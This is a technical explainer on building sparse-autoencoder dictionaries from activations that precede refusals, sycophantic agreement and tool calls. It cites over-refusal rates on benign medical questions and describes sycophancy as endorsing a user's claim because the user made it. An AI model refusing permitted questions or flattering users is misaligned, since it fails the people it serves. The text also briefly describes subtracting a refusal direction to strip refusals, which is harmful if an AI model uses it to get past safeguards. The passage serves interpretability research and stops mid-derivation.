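# Explaining refusals, sycophantic agreement and tool calls with features learned only from the activations that precede them

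## Activations, features and the moment of decision

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks to explain why a network produces its outputs. One common method, dictionary learning, breaks a language model's internal state into a small number of recognizable components called features. Researchers usually train the dictionary on a broad mix of text, but they could also train one only on the internal states that come just before a single behavior, such as a refusal, to see what it reveals about that behavior.

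Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how much paracetamol in one day counts as an overdose. The answer is in any nursing textbook, but the chatbot apologizes and says it cannot help. The student's instructor wants to know why. *CLINIC* (2025), an evaluation of language models for healthcare, includes instructions for generating similar questions, which are medically safe but contain words such as "overdose", "fatal" or "narcotics", to catch models that refuse on wording alone.

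Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, so an examiner who wants many refusals to study has to seek them out. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused in about 16 of 3,600 answers (0.44%), nearly all of them in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused.

### Before the first word of the answer

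Software first splits the student's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

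Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors at all token positions after layer $\ell$. The attention module, Attn, brings in information from other positions, which in a chatbot means earlier ones. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received, so the vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

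Whatever determines the first token of the answer therefore has to reach the position just before it. In a chatbot, that position comes after the student's question, because a template adds formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding directions related to refusal, collects activations at the last five of these positions because they carry less of the question's specific content and coincide with the computation that prepares the first token. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) narrows the site to a single control token at the boundary between the template and the answer. On every architecture tested, the activations there vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, although each vector has thousands of coordinates. What the model has computed about the question's content can reach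 this token only through the attention heads that write there. An explanation based on these activations may contain more about the coming reply than about what in the question prompted it.

This position is usually called the decision point. The name suits plain chat models because, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a model that does not reason in writing must decide whether to refuse before its first response token. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, and that text changes the outcome. In models distilled from a larger teacher, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a refusal measure that was high at the first generated position, fell during the reasoning and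 rose again toward its end.

Even without a chain of thought, the moment of decision is hard to locate. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracks the "verbalized thoughts" of a medical model token by token. While the model was still reading, a safety concern appeared in 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse and in none of 20 benign ones. The concern also appeared in six harmful requests that the model then answered, so it did not predict refusal. An explicit stance of refusing mostly appeared only as the answer began. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the process runs even later. Adding a harm-detection direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal words at that layer by 1.7 nats, but the gain had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token brought refusals back, with a recovery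 score of 0.65.

The choice of layer is just as open. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), researchers converted the activations at successive layers, or blocks, of a model into token scores, as if each block were the last. In 17 refusals of harmful requests, "sorry" never ranked first before block 22 and always did by block 23. This shows when the word becomes the top-ranked token, but the researchers warn that it does not show where the model decides to refuse. The decision point is best treated as a place to read the last activation before the answer begins. Testing whether the cause of the refusal is there requires an intervention.

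### Features and superposition

The activation the instructor wants to read is a long list of numbers. No single number in it means much because, as Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out its axes. One could rotate them, adjust the weights to match and leave the computation unchanged. The hidden units in the MLP blocks, called neurons, do have axes of their own, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

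Researchers therefore look for features, typically directions in activation space that correspond to a recognizable concept. A feature for "overdose" should be strong when the text concerns overdoses, and changing its strength should change what the model writes about them.

Superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, is a popular explanation for why neurons look so mixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension, where one feature pushes a number up and the other pushes it down. If both features are rarely present, a positive value almost always means the first is present and a negative value the second, so a decoder that cuts off at zero recovers both almost perfectly. Any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.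 It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues point out that mixed neurons can also arise in networks with no more features than neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns candidate feature directions from examples. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $D$ numbers, and computes a strength for each of $F$ latents, the entries of its dictionary. $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of latent $i$ is

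$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right).$$

This half is the encoder. $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a learned row of $D$ weights, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

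$\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the model's activation space, and the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these weights and biases to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda P(\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2, \qquad P(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2.$$

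$R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. $P$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every active latent adds to the penalty, so training favors descriptions that use few of them. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could shrink all the strengths and stretch the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. The penalty also pulls strengths below the values that would reconstruct best. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths on each input.

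The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ denotes an average over the training activations. A general dictionary is trained on activations from a broad mix of text, while a behavior-conditioned dictionary is trained only on activations that precede the chosen behavior. The equations are otherwise the same.

For the paracetamol question, an SAE at the decision point might return 2.1 times one direction, 1.4 times another and smaller amounts of a few dozen more. The SAE doesn't name these directions, so a person, or now often another language model, reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and proposes a label such as "drug dosages" or "self-harm".

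Two numbers usually accompany a trained dictionary. $L_0$ is the count of latents with nonzero strength on an input, averaged over inputs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each had an $L_0$ below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest, about 65% of the latents stayed silent over a sample of ten million tokens.

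Neither explained variance nor $L_0$ can guarantee that an explanation is correct. A dictionary can score well on explained variance by capturing whatever varies most, even if that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues review a case in which an SAE used 593 latents for the surroundings of one high-variance direction that hardly affected the model's output after the first token. In another experiment they review, a component with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector produced most of the vector's effect. When researchers swapped that component for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, two kinds of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. If $L_0$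 is too low, single latents blend features that tend to occur together, and if it is too high, latents form other meaningless mixtures.

### Are learned features necessary?

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train and only approximates the model, so it is worth using only if the neurons themselves are unreadable. Several groups disputed in 2026 that they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons, and he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each sign of a neuron's activation counted separately) have one main function. In *Neurons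 as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026) replied within weeks with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which held the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 entries, whereas an SAE uses a few hundred latents. That comparison overstates the SAE's advantage, though, because its latents describe one layer and leave part of it unexplained, while the neuron count covers the whole model.

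Work in the Anthropic Fellows program is more favorable to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The dispute is open, but it has limited bearing on the decision point, because an activation in the residual stream has no neurons of its own. It is the sum of what neurons and attention heads have added, and interpreting it still requires a set of directions.

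### Changing the run

Three interventions test whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Ablation removes a direction or component, or fixes it at its average value. An experimenter could hold the "self-harm" latent at its average and check whether the model still refuses the paracetamol question. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, the experimenter could take the decision-point activation from a question about vitamin C, which the model answers, and insert it into the paracetamol run. Steering adds or subtracts a direction during a run to change the behavior, for example by subtracting a "refusal" direction until the model gives the dose.

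For replacements of this kind, Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the replacement activation and $M$ is any single number computed from the output. For refusals, $M$ often compares the scores of typical opening words. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a refusal list that includes "I", "Sorry" and "cannot" and a compliance list that includes "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Such lists are crude, since "I" can also open a perfectly helpful answer.

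### Labeling the behavior

Before anyone can collect the activations that precede a behavior, they need a way to tell from the output alone whether the behavior occurred. Refusal is slightly harder to identify than it looks. *HealMed* counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) has a second language model judge each answer with a yes or no, and its instructions treat general safety advice without a direct response as a sign of refusal. If the chatbot had merely told the student to talk to a pharmacist, the two rules could have given different labels. *MedRiskEval* (2025) has a judge model score the answers over ten runs, and counts an average above 0.67 as refusal, below 0.33 as compliance, and anything between as partial refusal.

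Sycophantic agreement means endorsing a user's claim because the user made it. If the student insists that paracetamol cannot harm the liver and the model agrees, the observer must also ask the question neutrally to establish sycophancy. A correct answer to the neutral question suggests that the student's opinion made the difference. A tool call is the easiest behaviour to label, because the model emits a structured request to an outside program, such as a lookup in a drug database, which a few lines of code can detect. If the model writes ordinary text first, the decision point moves to the position just before the call.

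### Three answers to the instructor

The instructor can get three quite different answers about a labeled refusal. A dictionary lists which latents were active at the decision point and how strongly, in this case latents for drug dosages, self-harm and apology. A contrast compares the refusal with similar questions that the model answered and reports what differs. In its simplest form, the contrast gives a difference-in-means direction, which is the mean activation with the behavior minus the mean without it. Attribution estimates how much each latent or component raised the score of "Sorry".

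These answers can conflict. A latent for drug dosages may be strong in the paracetamol refusal and equally strong in a hundred dosage questions that the model answers. The inventory lists it near the top, the contrast cancels it out, and the trace may give it a small or large contribution, depending on how the later layers use it.

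## How to build a dictionary for one behavior

A dictionary for refusals starts from a record of what the model did. The model receives a prompt $p$ and produces a response $y$, and a labeling rule $b(p,y)$ returns 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Let $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}(p,y)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, where $t$ comes before the behavior begins. The training set is

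$$\mathcal{D}_b = \{\,\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}(p_i,y_i) \;:\; b(p_i,y_i)=1\,\}.$$

A behavior-conditioned dictionary is an SAE, or a similar method, trained with its usual loss on $\mathcal{D}_b$ alone. Activations from the same layer and position with $b=0$ form the contrast set, which is not used in training.

At the last token of the prompt, the activation depends on the prompt and not on the response that happens to follow. If the chatbot answers the paracetamol question ten times and refuses six times, the same vector enters $\mathcal{D}_b$ six times and the contrast set four times. Write $r(\mathbf{x})$ for the probability that a refusal follows activation $\mathbf{x}$, and $\bar r$ for the average of $r$ over all prompts. The loss is then

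$$\mathcal{L}_b = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\!\left[\frac{r(\mathbf{x})}{\bar r}\,\big(R(\mathbf{x})+\lambda P(\mathbf{x})\big)\right],$$

where the average runs over all prompts, refused or not. Conditioning on the behavior changes how much each example counts and leaves everything else alone. In particular, the loss gives a latent no credit for causing a refusal, or even for predicting one. A latent for the word "milligrams" will earn a place if enough refused questions mention milligrams.

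"Behavior-conditioned dictionary" and "behavior-conditioned decomposition" are not established names. Related work uses the terms "task SAEs", "domain-specific SAEs" and "specialized SAEs". The abbreviation SSAE means a specialized SAE in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), but a step-level SAE in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), whose decoder generates the text of a reasoning step from a sparse code and the preceding context. Nobody seems to have published a dictionary that exactly meets the definition above.

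### Data, selection and objective

"Refusal features" can come from three different procedures. One is to restrict the training data, as above. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) did this for a single task, in which a model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers trained "task SAEs" only on activations from such sentences, but did not sort the sentences by the model's answer.

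Another approach is to keep only the latents that seem relevant from a finished dictionary, which shortens the list without changing any direction. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combined the two approaches. They trained an SAE of 12,288 latents on 67,109 harmful and 67,109 harmless prompts, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They kept the 75 latents whose average strength differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts. The result is one of the closest things to a refusal dictionary, but both steps depend on the kind of prompt, not on whether the model refuses. In a separate evaluation the model refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts, so a "harmful" latent could just as well be active on requests that the model grants.

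The third procedure changes the objective, so that latents have to predict something about the output. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, cut web text into stretches of 16 tokens. An encoder reads the model's activations on one stretch and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder, which is a copy of the model with a small trainable adapter, receives only those concepts and has to predict the next stretch, $s_1,\dots,s_{16}$. Training lowers

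$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p_{\mathcal{D}}\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_{16})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_{16}$ are the activations, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the decoder's probability. No term rewards rebuilding the activation. A direction with a lot of variance and no bearing on the coming text is useless here, whereas an SAE would spend latents on it.

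Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the model. In one refusal of a harmful request, the model's stated reason was the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues call such uses of the decoder speculative. The new objective gave more readable concepts than ordinary SAEs when trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, but with more data, SAEs with 50 active latents did better.

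Training on web text makes this a general dictionary with a predictive objective. To specialize it for refusals, one could replace the next stretch of web text with the opening of the model's own answer. The training data would also need to include requests the model grants, because a decoder trained only on answers that open with "I'm sorry" can predict those words without using any concepts.

### Collecting the responses

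The responses used to build a refusal dictionary should come from the model under study. In a ready-made chat dataset, some other model or person wrote the responses, so labeling activations by them can mark a refusal where the model under study would have answered. These datasets save the work of generating responses and are reasonable for a general chat dictionary. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on 40.96 million tokens of such data.

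Still, it is worth copying how Li and colleagues prepared the text. They passed each conversation through the model separately, with its chat template. Many SAE pipelines instead join unrelated documents and cut them into blocks of equal length, so the model can attend to unrelated text earlier in the block. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 21.1% of the latents from the separate conversations met their standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two SAEs trained on joined blocks. Preparing the text this way matters even more for a decision point than for most positions, because the decision point exists only when the chat template is present.

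The number of prompts needed depends on which refusals the dictionary should cover. Habibi and colleagues found that their model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, collecting 50,000 refusals would require about 80,000 harmful prompts or 4.2 million harmless ones. At GPT-4o's refusal rate of 0.44% on the medical questions in *HealMed*, it would require about 11 million questions. A dictionary of justified refusals therefore takes far fewer prompts to build than one of unjustified refusals, which are the kind the nursing instructor has.

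A search can reduce the work of collecting examples. *Decoding Dark Matter* starts from a small seed set on a topic and retrieves related passages from the pretraining corpus. A researcher could do the same with a few dozen refused medical questions, find similar ones and run the model on them. The dictionary will lean toward whatever the seeds have in common, so if they are all about overdoses, most of its features will be too.

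### Labeling them

The easiest way to label refusals is to match a stock phrase. Habibi and colleagues measured refusal by the probability of the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of the refusals in their 11,000 labeled responses. The remaining 12% probably aren't a random sample, because the labeling rubric also includes refusals that redirect the user, decline only part of a request or correct its premise, and these would be less likely to begin with "I can't". A dictionary built on the phrase would miss whole kinds of refusal, and its latents might reflect the phrase as much as the decision to refuse.

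The probability of "I can't" is weaker still as a score. Given one refused and one granted request, it was higher for the refused one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge model that reads the whole response does better. On 100 responses, its labels agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.934). However, this method requires a full response and a judge call for every prompt.

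Sycophancy is harder, because the label also depends on how the model answers the neutral question. For a question $q$ and a user's opinion $o$, one can measure

$$s(q,o) = \Pr(\text{model endorses } o \mid q, o) - \Pr(\text{model endorses } o \mid q).$$

Suppose the student claims that paracetamol cannot harm the liver. The model endorses this claim in eight of ten responses when the student has made it and in one of ten when the question is neutral, so $s = 0.7$. If the student correctly says that too much paracetamol can damage the liver, the model might endorse the claim in all ten responses either way, so $s = 0$. A rule that counts agreements would rank the second case above the first for the sycophancy dictionary. If users are right 70% of the time and the model agrees with all of them, 70% of the training vectors selected by that rule precede correct answers.

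Having a judge rate responses one at a time causes a related problem. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, told a model to be excessively agreeable in some runs and honest in others. They had a second model score each response for sycophancy from 0 to 100 and dropped those that did not fit the instruction. The latents that best separated the two groups were about friendly farewells, letters of praise at work and pep talks. A latent for agreement with the user's statements ranked ninth. The contrast had mostly captured warmth, which sycophantic answers don't always have.

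A parser can detect tool calls without a judge, but it can't detect whether the model needed them. The rule still has to define which calls count, because "any call" and "a call the model did not need" produce different training sets.

### Choosing the layer and position

The choice of layer matters because harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations at many layers where the difference has little influence on the answer. Habibi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. Separation was widest at layer 7, but the model still refused 56% of harmful prompts when they suppressed the direction there. They trained their SAE at layer 10, where suppressing the direction removed every refusal and adding it made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts.

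These percentages come from 16 held-out prompts of each kind. Interventions at layers 9 and 10 both removed every refusal, and layer 10 induced refusals on 15 of 16 prompts, compared with 14 for layer 9. To suppress refusals, the researchers subtracted 2.1 times the component along the direction. This reverses the component and makes it slightly larger, so it is a stronger intervention than an ordinary ablation. The test shows that layer 10 is a good place to intervene, but it doesn't show that the model computes whether to refuse there.

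*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses similar rules. It picks the direction whose removal leaves the fewest refusals, provided that adding it causes some refusals of harmless prompts and removing it barely disturbs other outputs. It adds a useful limit by excluding the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may only suppress the refusal words themselves. All these tests require harmless prompts, so choosing the layer usually involves a contrast with them, even when the dictionary is trained only on refusals.

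For the position there are broadly three options. The first is a single token, such as the end-of-turn marker where Habibi and colleagues read their latents. It comes before the answer in every run and has the same form each time, so differences between vectors come from the prompt. But as the work on control tokens showed, much of the prompt's content may never reach it. (Their SAE was trained on all tokens of the prompts, so it is general with respect to position.)

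A second option is to pool the activations in a window of tokens. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) averaged the activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, assuming that a sentence does one to three things at a time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead took a single activation for each reasoning step, at the delimiter token between steps. Its SAE had 2,048 latents and learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to 500 mathematics problems.

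Zhang and colleagues waited until after training to have GPT-5 label the steps as reflection, backtracking or other. They then averaged the directions of latents specific to reflection. Weakening this average reduced the number of reflective steps on a set of competition problems from 90.5 to as few as 58.6, and strengthening it raised the number to as many as 166.9. So latents learned without labels can affect a behavior. But the training set contained every kind of step. A dictionary strictly for backtracking would be trained only on activations from the delimiters that come right before a backtracking step.

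The third option is to average a whole turn of the conversation. For a turn $T$ of $|T|$ tokens, Der and colleagues train on

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{x}_t,$$

which blurs details of single words and keeps what persists, such as topic, tone and style. Asked which list of latents described a turn more completely, a judge model preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. In a related test, that preference disappeared when the same judge had to continue an answer that someone had begun for it, so the figure depends on how one asks. Latents from single tokens were better for telling one text from another. They let a judge pick the right text out of ten 95% of the time, against 74% for turn averages.

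The assistant's turn is a poor source of features for explaining a refusal because it contains the refusal. An average of the activations over "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" describes the behavior rather than what preceded it. The user's turn avoids this problem but needs its own dictionary. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained on assistant turns reconstructed user turns with 1.5 to 3 times the error.

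### How far 50,000 refusals go

One position from each of 50,000 refusals gives 50,000 vectors. Ordinary SAEs learn from tens or hundreds of millions.

| Dictionary | Training vectors | Latents | Vectors per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der and colleagues, single tokens | 266 million | 32,768 | 8,100 |
| Huang and colleagues | 72 million | 32,768 | 2,200 |
| Habibi and colleagues | 20 million | 12,288 | 1,600 |
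| Der and colleagues, turn averages | 1.58 million | 32,768 | 48 |
| 50,000 refusals, large dictionary | 50,000 | 12,288 | 4 |
| 50,000 refusals, small dictionary | 50,000 | 256 | 195 |

The comparison somewhat understates how much data the refusals provide. Neighboring tokens in a text have much in common, so 266 million tokens are equivalent to far fewer independent examples, whereas 50,000 refusals can come from 50,000 different conversations. Still, four vectors per latent is too few. In a model with 3,072 numbers per activation, an SAE with 12,288 latents has about 75 million weights, and the refusals provide 154 million numbers to fit them. With 50,000 latents, the SAE could give each refusal its own latent and reconstruct the training set perfectly with one active latent per example. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* describes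 the same failure for its naming task, where the worst dictionary has one latent for every combination of names and positions and so adds no information to the list of prompts.

Shrinking the dictionary is a better remedy than taking five template positions per refusal, which would produce 250,000 vectors but no new refusals. With 256 latents, the existing data provide almost a hundred numbers per weight. A small dictionary also suits a control token where, according to the earlier measurements, activations vary in perhaps 8 to 15 effective dimensions.

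Small dictionaries are also more reproducible. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one with 15 latents five times from different random starts, 93.3% of the latents in one run had a close match in another, compared with the roughly 30% they cite for large SAEs. A latent that disappears on retraining can hardly be the reason for a refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) trained SAEs on only about ten examples, but used them to find which attention heads take part in a task, which is much easier than producing latents that a person can name.

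Before training, one should check how much the vectors have in common. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, vectors from a physical robot shared an offset of 88 to 95% of their length. No setting of the sparsity penalty gave a usable dictionary until the researchers subtracted the mean. Activations from one template token before one kind of answer probably also have a large shared component. Subtracting their mean makes training easier, and it also removes whatever all refusals have in common from the latents.

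### Four ways to train

The definition requires training from scratch on $\mathcal{D}_b$, which has the advantage that every latent comes from the behavior. But the SAE then has to learn everything from scarce data, including latents for ordinary matters such as the language of the question. *Domain-specific SAEs*, a post that compares several methods on school and college textbooks, used 1 to 10 million tokens per subject and gave the new SAE only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

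Fine-tuning takes a general SAE and continues training it on the refusals. The data only have to adjust existing latents, but those latents may therefore change too little to be worth renaming. In the textbook experiments, the encoder hardly changed, and the texts that most activated each latent were the same before and after fine-tuning.

A third method leaves the general SAE untouched and trains a second one on its errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction, the error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, the second SAE reads the original activation and predicts that error:

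$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\mathrm{res}}\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{\mathrm{res}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{\mathrm{res}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only a few latents active, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the sparsity penalty. The final reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}+\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The second decoder has no bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. Koriagin and colleagues used 1,024 extra latents, with about five active at a time. They trained on a billion tokens for each of three domains, 20,000 times the refusal budget.

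This avoids training the second SAE to relearn what the general one already captures, but its latents explain only what the general one misses. If the general dictionary already has a good latent for self-harm, training doesn't push the new one to learn it. An auditor who reads only the new dictionary's latents could therefore miss the main cause of the refusal.

The last method mixes extra examples of the behavior into broad data. Anthropic tried this for a topic rather than a behavior (*Circuits Updates*, 2024), after finding that an SAE with 34 million latents had few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents were about making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. When Anthropic added synthetic texts on biological weapons to the data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens. Anthropic presents the result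 as preliminary.

If $q$ is the broad distribution of activations and $q_b$ the distribution before refusals, oversampling trains on

$$q_\rho = (1-\rho)\,q + \rho\,q_b .$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives the general dictionary, and $\rho=1$ gives the behavior-conditioned one. If there are few refusals, raising $\rho$ requires repeating them. To make 50,000 refusals 5% of a mix with 20 million other vectors, each would have to appear about 21 times, and this repetition brings back the risk that the dictionary memorizes them. *Decoding Dark Matter* gets a similar effect by changing the loss instead, using a "tilted" objective that gives more weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst.

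Experiments have to determine which variant gives the best latents, and in the domain results so far, the best variant depends on the measure. Training data can matter a good deal for refusals. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than one trained on general text.

### Naming and testing the latents

In a refusal dictionary, the texts that activate a latent most strongly are all refused prompts, which can easily bias the name it is given. For example, the top examples for a dosage latent will all be alarming questions about dosages, so a labeler may well call it "dangerous drug requests". Running the finished dictionary over answered questions and ordinary text would show that the latent also activates on harmless mentions of dosages. This check takes little compute because it requires no further training.

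Habibi and colleagues guard against vague names by showing a labeling model, for each latent, the eight prompts that activate it most, the eight that activate it least, and six that activate it much more than they activate comparable latents. Two researchers checked 25 of the names and gave them an average score of about 0.77 out of 1. Venhoff and colleagues had far fewer latents to name, and found that 14 of 15 names for one model matched a label written by a person.

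The final step is to test the dictionary on prompts that were not used to train it. The training and test sets must not share prompts, and preferably should not share paraphrases either, such as "how much paracetamol is fatal" and "what is a fatal amount of paracetamol". Prompts from new sources make a stricter test. Habibi and colleagues selected and evaluated latents on 11,000 prompts, 9,200 of which came from the SAE's own training set.

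They also used a linear model to test whether the 75 selected latents could predict refusals. It was right 69.6% of the time on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing "answered". On harmful prompts alone, half of which were refused, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The linear model may be partly responsible for these weak results, because it learned to predict the probability of "I can't" and so has the same flaws as that measure. But the researchers had also chosen the latents for distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and such latents don't necessarily predict which harmful prompts the language model will refuse.

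## What refusals alone cannot show

Suppose the instructor now has a dictionary trained on 50,000 refusals and wants to know why the chatbot refused the paracetamol question instead of answering it. There is a simple argument that the dictionary can't explain this. Every training activation comes before a refusal, so the component that separates refusals from answers has nearly the same value in all of them. An SAE can store a constant in its decoder bias, which has no sparsity penalty, so it needs no latent for that component. Its latents therefore describe how refusals differ from one another, which can help sort them into kinds, but leave out what distinguishes them from answers.

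### What the bias absorbs

Take an SAE trained on vectors $\mathbf{z}$, and add the same fixed vector $\mathbf{m}$ to every training example, so that $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{m}$. Two adjustments make the SAE fit the new data as well as the old:

$$\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} \to \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{m}, \qquad b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \to b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i - \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{m}.$$

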